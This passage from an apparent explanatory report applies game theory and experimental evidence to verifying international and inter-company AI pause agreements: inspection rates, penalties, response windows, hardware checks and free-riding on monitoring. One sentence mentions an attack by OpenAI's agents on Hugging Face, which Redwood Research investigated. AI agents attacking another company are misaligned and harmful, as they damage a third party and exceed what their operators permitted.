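| Decides each time, inspection cost doubled | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Guarantees 41% | 41% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Guarantees 41%, inspection cost doubled | 41% | 0% | 0.82 |
| Guarantees 37% | 37% | 100% | 6.67 |

When A guarantees an inspection rate, the cost of inspection affects how much A pays but not whether B complies. A guarantee can be worthwhile even when an inspection costs more than the violation it would catch. Suppose an inspection cost 12 and a missed violation cost 10. If A decided case by case, it would never inspect, so B would always violate and A would lose 10 per round. If A guaranteed a 41% inspection rate, B would comply and A would lose only the average cost of inspections, 4.92 per round.

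A guaranteed monitoring budget can therefore deter more than a discretionary one of the same average size. But the guarantee is hard to keep. After several years of inspections that find nothing, A's legislature may decide that they are a waste and cut the inspection rate from 41% to 37%. If B knew the new rate, it would gain an average of 0.3 per round by violating, and A's loss would rise from 0.41 to 6.67.

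A also has to estimate the threshold, since only B knows exactly what g and f are. If a successful violation were worth 6 to B instead of 4, A would need to inspect at least half the time. A can inspect well above its estimate to be safe, because even if it guaranteed an inspection in every round, it would lose 1.0, no more than it loses without any guarantee.

A's legislature can make such a promise believable by approving the money for many years at once, or the treaty can do so by requiring the inspections and leaving their timing to a lottery. A can also pay most of the cost in advance. Once a device is recording a data centre's traffic, checking another sample costs very little, so A saves less by skipping a check. In the game, spending money on equipment before the first round lowers c in every later round, which should reduce violations even if A never promises anything.

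Both B and whoever funds A's inspectors have to be able to see that A is keeping its promise. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent but can observe only how many offenders the agent detects. When different amounts of monitoring produce the same number of detections, the authority can only get the agent to supply the smallest amount. A's inspectors would detect nobody if they worked hard enough to deter B, or if they did no inspections at all. To tell the two apart, A's government would have to count inspections instead of violations.

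A cap on the number of inspections can weaken deterrence even when the average inspection rate looks high enough. Suppose the treaty allows A five inspections in twelve months, with no more than one in any month, which is an average rate of 42%. B can count the inspections, and once A has used all five, B can cheat safely for the rest of the year. Von Stengel gives a formula for A's best random schedule. With the payoffs used here, that schedule leaves B a 20% chance of reaching a month in which A has no inspections left. The chance is 47% with three inspections and about 10% with six.

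Suppose that A draws lots every month, with a 41% chance of an inspection and no annual limit. A would make about 4.9 visits in an average year, slightly fewer than under the quota, and B could never be sure of a month without an inspection. A would need a reserve of money and staff for years with more visits than average.

### Replacing detection with penalties

If inspections are expensive, it is tempting to do fewer of them and threaten something worse. The economist Gary Becker provided the classic argument for this. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treats law enforcement as a set of choices about public spending: how much to spend on police and courts, which helps to determine the chance of catching an offender, and how severely to punish those convicted. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that Becker counted the cost of fighting crime along with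 the cost of crime itself, so the best outcome for society generally includes some crime. The argument for replacing detection with penalties has four steps:

1. A potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.
2. A high chance of a small penalty can therefore deter as much as a low chance of a large one.
3. Raising the chance of detection takes staff and equipment, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing.
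4. The cheapest way to achieve a given amount of deterrence is to spend less on detection and increase the penalty.

Becker's trade-off, in which larger penalties replace frequent inspections, works in the inspection game only if A can commit to its inspections in advance. With a penalty of 6, A must then inspect B just over 40% of the time to deter violations. With a penalty of 36, it must inspect just over 10% of the time, and with a penalty of 396 just over 1%, so its inspection costs fall almost to nothing. Tsebelis showed that if A decides case by case, a larger penalty makes A inspect less without making B comply more.

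Between states, the third step is the weakest. A government can raise a domestic fine by changing the law, and courts and police will collect it, but no court can fine B in the same way. A has to impose the penalty itself, perhaps by cutting off trade or resuming its own training, which also hurts A. A penalty of 396 will not deter B if B believes that A would rather overlook a violation than carry out the threat. The harm A can inflict is also limited.

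Large penalties also make false alarms more dangerous. If each round carried a 1% chance that A would punish B by mistake, an honest B facing a penalty of 396 would lose almost 4 per round on average, about as much as it could gain from a successful violation. No sensible government would sign on those terms. Given how often Kimpson's sensor raised false alarms, A would need much stronger evidence before imposing a penalty this large.

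The first two steps assume that B's leaders care only about the average outcome. People who enjoy taking risks respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. A government that believes it will lose the AI race might behave the same way, because it has little to lose.

This argument fails for a violation that could win the race outright. If B's secret training run produced a system that gave it a decisive advantage, B might be able to ignore any sanction A imposed afterwards, so the penalty would apply only if A found the run within the response window. The gain, g, would also be far larger. If g were 400 instead of 4 and the penalty were still 6, A would have to detect 98.5% of violations in time. Inspections that missed 2% of violations could not deter B, however often A carried them out. To bring the required rate back to 40%, A would need a penalty of 600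 that it could still impose on a state that had nearly won, so A has to spend money on detecting this kind of violation.

### What happens in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes Rauhut's test of the inspection game with 196 students at the University of Leipzig. The students first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and they played 30 rounds for small sums. In each round, a computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one of them and earned 10 points for catching a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low punishment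 and others with the high one.

If the participants had played the mixed equilibrium, half of the thieves would have stolen under either punishment, because the predicted theft rate was the cost of an inspection divided by the reward, or 5/10. Raising the punishment would have reduced inspections from 83% to 20%. According to preliminary estimates in Rauhut's conference slides, *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (2006), the higher punishment reduced thefts by about 21 percentage points, where the theory predicted no change, and inspections by only 15 points instead of the predicted 63.

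The inspectors did inspect less when the punishment rose, as Tsebelis argued they would, but the drop was much smaller than the equilibrium required. They inspected too little when the punishment was low, which the thieves exploited, and too much when it was high, which hurt the thieves. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) also reports that the participants learned slowly. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who made random errors in judging others' behavior or in choosing their own, and concluded that punishment deters people because they are imperfect strategists.

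It is unclear whether governments would behave more like the students or more as the theory predicts. They might follow the theory more closely because they have analysts who can work out an equilibrium and finance ministries that look for inspections to cut. But the students had 30 rounds to learn, while two states might face a decision about a major violation only once. The students also met new, anonymous partners in each round, so they couldn't build reputations, whereas A and B would remember each other's behaviour for decades. The experiments show that a harsher penalty can reduce violations if the monitor doesn't cut its inspections too much in response, which is another reason to fix the inspection rate before raising the penalty.

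The Leipzig experiment kept the cost of inspection constant, so it can't show whether violations double when that cost doubles. In his slides, Rauhut nevertheless recommended strong incentives for inspectors as the efficient policy, and planned a further experiment on those incentives.

In other laboratory games, the inspector is an employer who can reward or punish workers with or without inspecting them. Rewards proved more effective than punishments, and employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards. A might similarly offer B something valuable, such as access to advanced chips, for each year of good behaviour. But A would be strengthening a rival that might use the reward to overtake it, which employers in these games don't have to fear from their workers.

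### What happens when a tax authority announces audits

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a tax field experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the others. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

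The letters are the closest evidence here to a guaranteed inspection rate, because they told people the chance of an audit before they filed their returns. Kleven and colleagues found that people who received a letter reported more of the income that only they could report, and that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability. This supports the idea that announcing an inspection rate deters cheating when people believe the announcement. The recipients had good reason to believe it, because the Danish tax authority has the legal power to audit anyone. B would have to judge whether A's inspectors will come and whether its own officials will let them in.

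The audits also showed that people evaded tax far more on income they reported themselves. According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, they evaded tax on 37% of that income, but on only 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer, reported to the authority. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so evasion was only about 2% overall. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that low evasion in rich countries has more to do with third-party reporting than with moral reluctance to cheat.

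An AI agreement could make similar use of third parties. Chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom, and electricity companies know how much power a data centre draws. If they reported to A directly, A could check most of B's declaration without sending inspectors, and save them for the parts that only B could report. Each inspection would still cost the same, but A would need far fewer of them.

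The comparison with tax has limits. An employer gains little by helping a worker evade tax, but a powerful state can order its own electricity company to falsify the figures. It can also change its monitor's budget or rules, which no single taxpayer can do to the tax authority. Reports from chip makers in a third country, or in A, would be more reliable.

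## When monitoring costs more than an agreement is worth

In the inspection game, A and B have already signed their agreement. Before that, each state has to decide whether to sign, and it will refuse if the monitoring needed to keep the other side honest costs more than the agreement is worth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines both decisions in one model, in which two states pause their research on more capable AI but continue their safety research. A leads B by six months.

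A voluntary agreement then needs enough monitoring to deter a secret advance, and that monitoring must cost each state no more than the state gains by cooperating.

### Four outcomes

A proposes an amount of monitoring, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, both states race. If B accepts, each state pays for monitoring in advance and then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. Suppose only B advances. If A finds out within the response window, A restarts its research and both states race. If A finds out too late or not at all, B achieves a breakout, an advance that the other side fails to answer in time.

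Each of the two states values survival at 1 and strategic control over AI at another 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out. Developing AI costs a state 0.8, and pausing costs it 0.2. In a catastrophe, both states lose the value of survival and control but still bear the costs. A catastrophe becomes more likely as more states develop AI.

| Outcome for one state | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
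|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and the other waits | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: the other breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring, both states race. Each would gain 1.5 if both cooperated instead, with 0.9 coming from lower risk and 0.6 from spending less on development.

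### The deterrence bound and the participation bound

Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if B were cheating. Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). If B advances while A complies, B gets 3.2 with that probability and 1.0 otherwise. B has paid for monitoring whatever it does, so the payment doesn't affect its choice. B prefers to comply if

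3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5. Taking logarithms gives the deterrence bound:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w

At the start of the pause, the response window is 12 months, so deterrence requires 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, A would take 31 months on average to notice that B was cheating.

The participation bound comes from the cost. Gan assumes that monitoring at rate m costs each state 27m. A state that signs therefore gets 2.5 − 27m, and a state that refuses gets 1.0. It signs only if

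m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556

At first the agreement passes both tests, because deterring a breakout takes at least 0.0319 findings a month and the states are willing to pay for up to 0.0556. Monitoring costs each state 0.86, a little over half of what it gains by cooperating. The two bounds meet when the response window is 6.89 months, and with any shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

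### Why the response window shrinks

B is six months behind A but would need 12 months to catch up if A paused. Gan attributes 81% of B's initial progress to diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader, and B has less to learn from A as the gap narrows. In the model, A's response window is this catch-up time minus any time A needs to restart.

During the pause, both states keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. After 24 months, B has 16 times as much compute and could do its own research four times as fast. The gap between the two states' models hasn't changed, but B could now close it in 5.74 months.

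| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Cost to each state | Within the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause would remain that A would restart before B could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if either A needed two months to restart its research or compute doubled every three months instead of every six.

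Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but A and B could limit it. If neither state added chips during the pause, the response window would stop shrinking. Inspectors can already count chips, so this limit may be one of the easier terms to verify at known sites.

A and B could also make the agreement more valuable. Suppose B commits to as much safety research as A does, and inspectors check that too. In Gan's example, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes a breakout less tempting. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5, if checking the safety research adds little to the cost.

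### Closer rivals have less time

A follower with as much compute as the leader doesn't depend on diffusion, so its progress doesn't slow as it closes the gap. If B had as much compute as A but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring B would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either state would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

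If the two states also had equally capable models, any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead. Gan then has to ask how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement works at the baseline price. If a decisive lead requires 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

A pause between close rivals is also hard to sustain in a different model. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) compared the value of winning a race to superintelligence with the harm of losing control of it. They found that a mutual pause can serve both states' interests if they fear losing control enough. But when the states are nearly level, a little corner-cutting can decide who wins, and racing is the only stable outcome unless the feared loss is very large. Their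 model doesn't include verification, so this result doesn't depend on a shrinking window.

### Deterrence without assurance

At the deterrence bound, A has only about a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to deter B because getting caught lowers B's payoff by 2.2, while a successful breakout gives B only 0.7 more than cooperation. But if B cheated anyway, it would succeed about 68% of the time.

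A has good reasons to want more protection than that. It can't see B's payoffs, and B's leaders may value a breakout more than A supposes. Part of B's government might also start a secret programme without weighing the consequences for the whole state. Assurance is the confidence that A would catch a breakout if one happened, whatever the reason for it. To keep the chance of missing one below β, A needs

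m ≥ ln(1/β)/w

For a 5% chance over 12 months, this is about 0.25 findings a month. At Gan's price, monitoring at that rate would cost each state 6.7, about 4.5 times what each gains from cooperating.

| Chance of catching a breakout within 12 months | Findings a month | Cost to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (just enough to deter) | 0.032 | 0.9 |
| 49% (the most they will pay for) | 0.056 | 1.5 |
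| 80% | 0.134 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 0.250 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 0.384 | 10.4 |

The price of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to about 6 to make 95% assurance affordable at the start of the pause, and to below 3 by month 24. A legislature that demands near-certain detection before ratifying could therefore reject an agreement that would have deterred B.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Anyone can check the two bounds with a calculator, but the catch-up times come from a simulation and rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that B is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a paused leader. Some other assumptions hardly matter. For example, if AI takes twice as long, at full speed, to go from automating programming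 to surpassing human scientists in every field, the last workable date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

The value of a breakout matters much more. At 3.2, it is worth only 28% more than cooperating. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether powerful AI could give one state a lasting ability to get its way everywhere. They doubt this is technically possible, but note that the gains could be so large that a state would accept almost any penalty for breaking its word. They were writing about US promises not to exploit such an advantage, but a state deciding whether to break out faces the same temptation.

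In Gan's formula, the agreement is unworkable from the first day if a breakout is worth more than about 3.9. If it were worth 32, ten times the assumed value, A would need a 95% chance of catching it just to deter B, and deterrence would cost as much as the assurance in the table. The required monitoring grows logarithmically, much more slowly than the breakout's value, but the amount the states will pay doesn't grow at all.

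Gan's price for monitoring may instead be too high. In Gan's model, each state spends 0.86 on monitoring at the start of the pause, more than the 0.8 that developing the AI would cost. In the budget for thirty data centres, monitoring came to little more than 1% of the four companies' estimated AI investment. If that budget could produce 0.0319 findings a month, Gan's price would be nearly a hundred times too high, and the cost of inspectors and equipment would rarely stop an agreement. But most of that money goes to monitoring known sites, and nobody has measured how often it would expose a hidden one.

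Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so any harm from disclosing secrets is additional. The agreement could not begin if monitoring cost about 74% more, or if leaked secrets did each state harm equivalent to about three-quarters of what it spends on monitoring. If resource costs are as low as the thirty-site budget implies, the harm from disclosure is the more likely reason for a state to refuse. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it needs can itself threaten a state's security.

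The model also assumes that A has lost its position once B overtakes A's paused research. In the simulation, B could break out on the first day and overtake A, but A would restart on schedule after 36 months and still be the first to build systems that surpass human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Gan's dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because B could use it before A recovered.

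Passing both tests doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both sides racing is still an equilibrium, as both sides cheating was in the prisoner's dilemma. The model assumes that every finding is true and public, but a monitor that competes with the party it monitors may have reasons to misreport or withhold what it finds.

### More danger does not always help

A finding deters B only if A would act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, draw a related distinction between verification, which provides information about the other party, and enforcement, which makes defection less attractive. In Gan's example, A enforces the agreement by restarting. B can believe A would do so because A gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from continuing to wait.

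That changes if racing is too dangerous. In the simulation, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both states race from the beginning, compared with 40% in the example. At that risk, A would rather let B win than race. B knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters B. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, and A's threat to race becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the shrinking window has made the agreement too expensive. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, A's threat is believable from the start, but the states gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

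Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about high risk. They model two companies whose AI becomes dangerous when its capabilities advance faster than safety research. Each company learns what the other has developed only after a fixed delay, and monitoring costs nothing. When the risk is low, the companies can't sustain a safe pace, however short the delay. At intermediate risk, they can if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the risk is high, they can sustain a safe pace with any delay, because a company that raced unseen would endanger its own profits. Gan assumes that a breakout always has a higher payoff than cooperation, which rules out this last case.

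Monitoring may still matter when the risk of disaster is high. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing can be an equilibrium whatever the delay. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

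### Faster checks through hardware

In Gan's model, faster detection costs proportionally more. Checks built into the chips could change that, because most of their cost is paid before anyone cheats. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose sealing a small processor with each AI chip to produce trustworthy evidence of what the chip computes. If A and B did not trust a single design, each could supply its own processor for every chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. For the 3 million chips in the thirty-site budget, at $30,000 each, the overhead would rise from $4.5 billion to $9 billion.

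They argue for stability by comparing the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting. They give cooperation a value of 1, winning the race a value of 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0, and they assume a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the first state to defect wins with probability q, barring a catastrophe, its expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.9 × q, which is less than the payoff from cooperating when q is below about 0.74. Near-real-time checks would let the other side respond almost immediately, so the race would begin nearly level and q would be close to 0.5.

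This result also depends on the value of winning. If victory were worth twice as much as cooperation, q would have to stay below 0.56. If it were worth more than about 2.2 times as much, even instant detection would not deter cheating, because a state would prefer an even race to keeping the agreement. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that both states prefer cooperating to racing.

Hardware checks also cover only the chips that carry them. B could stockpile older chips, manufacture new ones without the processor, or claim that a shipment had gone missing. A would still have to look for those chips using slower, more expensive methods, and Gan's bounds would apply to that search.

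Even perfect verification leaves both states with many chips that they can turn to forbidden work as soon as the agreement breaks down. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could lead to an extremely rapid and dangerous race. The stock of chips also grows throughout the pause, so the race would be faster if the agreement collapsed later. They consider a verification-only agreement unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage before others could respond. With near-real-time checks, that might mean gaining it within hours, which they didn't find particularly plausible in April 2025.

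Chips could instead have locks that block forbidden work, which would prevent a sudden exit. But if B found a flaw in the lock, it could unlock its chips while A's remained locked, and A might need a long time to catch up. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that an agreement based on checking would probably be more stable than one based on locks, provided the checks address the risks that led the states to sign.

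## Why monitoring is underfunded, and what changes when a competitor does it

Gan's model has two states, and each pays for its own monitoring because there is no third state to do it. In a larger agreement, A and four other states might all want B to keep its promise. Inspectors from any one of the five can protect them all, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

### Monitoring as a public good

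Economists call something a public good if it is hard to stop others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest, as with street lighting. Monitoring is a public good when the monitor announces what it finds. If A discovers a secret training run in B and makes it public, the other four states learn about it without paying for the monitoring. If A's monitoring deters B from starting the run, they benefit even if A announces nothing.

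Suppose each of the five states would pay up to $40 million a year to be certain of catching a violation instead of certain of missing it. Together they spend M million dollars on monitoring, and the detection probability is

p = 1 − e^(−M/10)

The first $10 million buys a 63% chance of detection, and the next $10 million raises it only to 86%. These amounts are illustrative and far smaller than the budget for thirty data centres, but multiplying every dollar figure by 100 would not change the percentages.

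When total spending is M, another $1 million raises the detection probability by about e^(−M/10)/10. A state that considers only its own benefit keeps paying until that increase is worth no more to it than it costs:

40 × e^(−M/10)/10 = 1

This gives M = 10 ln 4, or 13.9, and a detection probability of 75%. Once the total reaches $13.9 million, no state will add to it, regardless of who paid. The last $1 million bought 2.5 percentage points of detection, worth $1 million to the state that paid and $5 million to all five states combined.

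If the five states decided together, they would count the full $200 million that detection is worth to them combined. Replacing 40 with 200 in the equation gives M = 10 ln 20, or 30.0, and a detection probability of 95%. After subtracting what they spend, the five states gain a total of $160 million when they decide together and $136 million when each acts alone.

The difference between a 75% and a 95% chance of detection could decide whether B complies. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A needed a detection probability above 90% to deter B if a secret lead was worth 21 to B, so monitoring at 95% would be enough but monitoring at 75% would not.

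The gap widens as more states join. With ten such states, the joint optimum rises to $36.9 million, but states acting alone still stop at $13.9 million. The calculation also doesn't determine which of them pays the $13.9 million. Each would prefer that another state pay, and nobody monitors B while they wait.

### When the monitor is a competitor

Now suppose that A competes with B, so that catching B brings A a private value v on top of the 40. The other four states get none of it. It isn't a gain to the group as a whole either, if the group includes B, because whatever customers or strategic position A wins by catching B, B loses. The joint optimum therefore stays at $30 million, but A now spends until

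(40 + v) × e^(−M/10)/10 = 1

which gives M = 10 ln((40 + v)/10), or nothing if 40 + v is 10 or less. The table assumes that only A has the access needed to monitor B.

| A's private value v ($m) | A spends ($m) | Detection probability | Gain to the five states, minus spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 75% | 136 |
| 160 | 30.0 | 95% | 160 |
| 360 | 36.9 | 97.5% | 158 |
| −30 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

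When v = 160, which is the value of detection to the other four states, A pays for exactly the right amount of monitoring even if it doesn't care about them. Its rivalry with B happens to make up for the benefits it ignores, but nothing ensures that v will be the right size.

Fear of losing the race can produce a private value like this. If B trains a more powerful system in secret, all five states face any danger it poses, but only A loses its lead. A would pay extra to avoid losing it. The other four might also prefer A to lead, perhaps because they are its allies. Part of v would then benefit them too, and they would want more than $30 million of monitoring.

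The United States paid for its Cold War spy satellites because it wanted to know what the Soviet Union was building, whether or not a treaty limited it. In 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that US intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors have large quantities of compute and how they are using it. The agencies would want much of that information even without an AI safety agreement, so the United States could fund part of the search for hidden data centres for competitive reasons alone.

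The gain from a rival's punishment can raise v further. Suppose the agreement bars a violator from large training runs for a year. If A catches B, A has a year to take B's customers. With v = 360, A spends $6.9 million more than the joint optimum. The extra spending raises detection by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth only $5 million to the five states.

Overspending does little financial harm. A's private value would have to reach about $5.7 billion before the group was worse off than with no rivalry. The calculation leaves out what extra inspections cost B. B is also more likely to be spied on or falsely accused when A has a stronger interest in catching it.

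How A monitors B can depend on whether A fears losing or hopes to gain. If A mainly fears losing the race, it wants B to comply, so it has a strong reason to tell B about its inspections. If A mainly wants B punished, it gains only when B cheats, so it might prefer to monitor in secret, or to let a small violation grow into one that carries a larger penalty.

Private value can also be negative. Suppose A is cheating too, and expects that exposing B would lead inspectors to its own secret run, which would cost A $30 million. With v = −30, detection is worth only $10 million to A, too little to justify spending even the first dollar. The other four states would still fund $13.9 million of monitoring between them if they had the same access to B, but if they were relying on A, nobody would be monitoring B.

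A monitor that depends on its rival faces a similar conflict. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it and sells it computing power, so it would lose money if a finding halted Anthropic's training. A monitor can also depend on AI companies through its funder. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The next wave of that funder's money depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. A finding that delayed a listing could therefore reduce the money available for later investigations, though this doesn't show that Redwood held anything back.

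Investors, like competitors, may have a private reason to fund monitoring. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, the institute's founder, thinks investors may demand safety audits to make sure they are not taking on unknown risks. An investor would pay for an audit to protect itself, and the public would also benefit if it could see the results.

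### The keenest party pays

Under an agreement between AI companies, several competitors could monitor the same firm, each with a different private value. Suppose five companies monitor a sixth. Detection is worth $40 million to each of them, as before, but the three closest rivals have private values of $160 million, $80 million and $20 million.

| Total value of detection to the company ($m) | It would spend if nobody else did ($m) | It actually spends ($m) | Its gain, minus spending ($m) |
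|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 160 |
| 120 | 24.8 | 0 | 114 |
| 60 | 17.9 | 0 | 57 |
| 40 | 13.9 | 0 | 38 |
| 40 | 13.9 | 0 | 38 |

The company that values detection most pays for all the monitoring. Once it has spent $30 million, another $1 million would raise the detection probability by only half a percentage point. That increase is worth $0.6 million to the company that values detection at $120 million, so it free-rides like the rest. Adding more rivals doesn't increase total spending unless one of them values detection more than the current payer does.

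Each company also has a reason to understate how much it values monitoring. If the company that values it most could convince the others that it would pay nothing, the company that values it second most would spend $24.8 million and reach a detection probability of 92%. The first company would then gain $183 million while spending nothing, compared with $160 million when it pays. Negotiators who ask companies what monitoring is worth to them should therefore expect low answers.

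Outside money may improve monitoring less than the donor hopes. If a foundation gave $10 million, the company most willing to fund monitoring would cut its own spending from $30 million to $20 million. The detection probability would stay at 95%, and the company would save $10 million.

Military alliances show a similar pattern. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, found that NATO's larger members spent disproportionately more on defence, as they would if smaller allies relied on protection that the larger ones would buy anyway. The contributions were less lopsided than in the table, partly because an army also serves its country's own purposes outside the alliance.

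### Deliberate inattention

State A can want state B to comply and still prefer not to discover that B is cheating. Suppose that discovering a violation would oblige A to cut off trade with B, which would cost A $30 million. Detection would again be worth only $10 million to A, so A would spend nothing on monitoring. A prefers not to know because it would have to respond, and it would lose nothing by looking if it could ignore what it found.

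A government can also collect evidence of a violation and then decline to declare one. From 1985, US law allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The United States was using Pakistan to supply Afghan fighters against the Soviet army, and cutting off aid would have endangered that operation. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept signing the certificates while evidence of a weapons programme accumulated. Bush refused to sign only in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

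Some people avoid unwelcome information even when it is free. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked students to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When the students knew that taking $6 would leave a partner with $1 instead of $5, 74% took the smaller amount. In another version, they didn't know which choice would hurt the partner but could find out by clicking a button for free, and 44% didn't click. The students were individuals protecting their self-image. A government may have to justify its ignorance to a legislature or an opposition party, but it also has much more than a dollar at stake.

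Automatic penalties make A's threat more believable, but they also increase what A pays when it finds a violation. Milder responses to minor violations would lower that cost. If A's response cost it $10 million instead of $30 million, A would spend $11 million on monitoring and detect 67% of violations.

The parties could also give the monitoring to an independent inspectorate, which wouldn't bear the cost of responding to a violation, such as lost trade. States that would rather not know about violations could still keep its budget small. Inspections that the treaty requires are harder to avoid, because A would have to break the agreement to skip them.

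### Whether people pay to watch and punish

The public-good calculation assumes that each party weighs only its own gains and costs. In experiments, people often pay more than it predicts to keep others honest. Yamagishi (1986), in *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good*, studied 48 groups of four people. Each member could keep some money or give it to the group, and could also pay into a fund that fined whoever gave least. Members paid into the fund, although a selfish member would have left that to the others, and those who trusted others least paid the most. This is encouraging for A and B, since distrust made members more willing to pay for enforcement.

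*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) describes an experiment with a stronger temptation to free-ride. 240 students played in groups of four, which changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Each student received 20 units of money, and every unit given to the common project returned 0.4 units to each of the four members. A student could then spend one unit to take three from someone else, but would not benefit if that person behaved better later.

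Even so, 84% of the students punished someone at least once in six rounds, and they mostly punished members who had given less than average. In the last round with punishment, 39% gave everything they had, while 59% gave nothing in the last round without it.

The students in both experiments learned for free who had given too little and paid only to punish them, but in an AI agreement the expensive part is finding the violation. *Social norms, information, and trust among strangers* (Duffy, Xie and Lee, 2013) describes an experiment in which players had to decide whether to trust a stranger and could pay a small fee to see how that person had behaved before. Most didn't buy the information, but trust and trustworthiness still rose significantly. Apparently a few buyers were enough to make people careful, and everyone else benefited without paying.

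Outside the laboratory, monitoring can be a far greater burden than a small fee. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional cooperation and costly monitoring explain success in forest commons management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that managed shared forests. They used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Conditional cooperators spent more time than free-riders on unpaid forest patrols, and groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests.

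AI rivals, like forest users, expect to deal with one another for years. But forest users who patrol don't hope to drive their neighbours out of the forest, and the students in the experiments didn't stand to gain a lasting advantage when a fellow student lost money. The experiments also involved sums that people could easily afford, whereas a finance minister can't approve $1.3 billion for inspectors just to satisfy a sense of fairness. The results suggest that spending needn't fall all the way to the level predicted for selfish actors, but they can't show how close rival governments would come to the joint optimum.

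### Victims as cheap monitors

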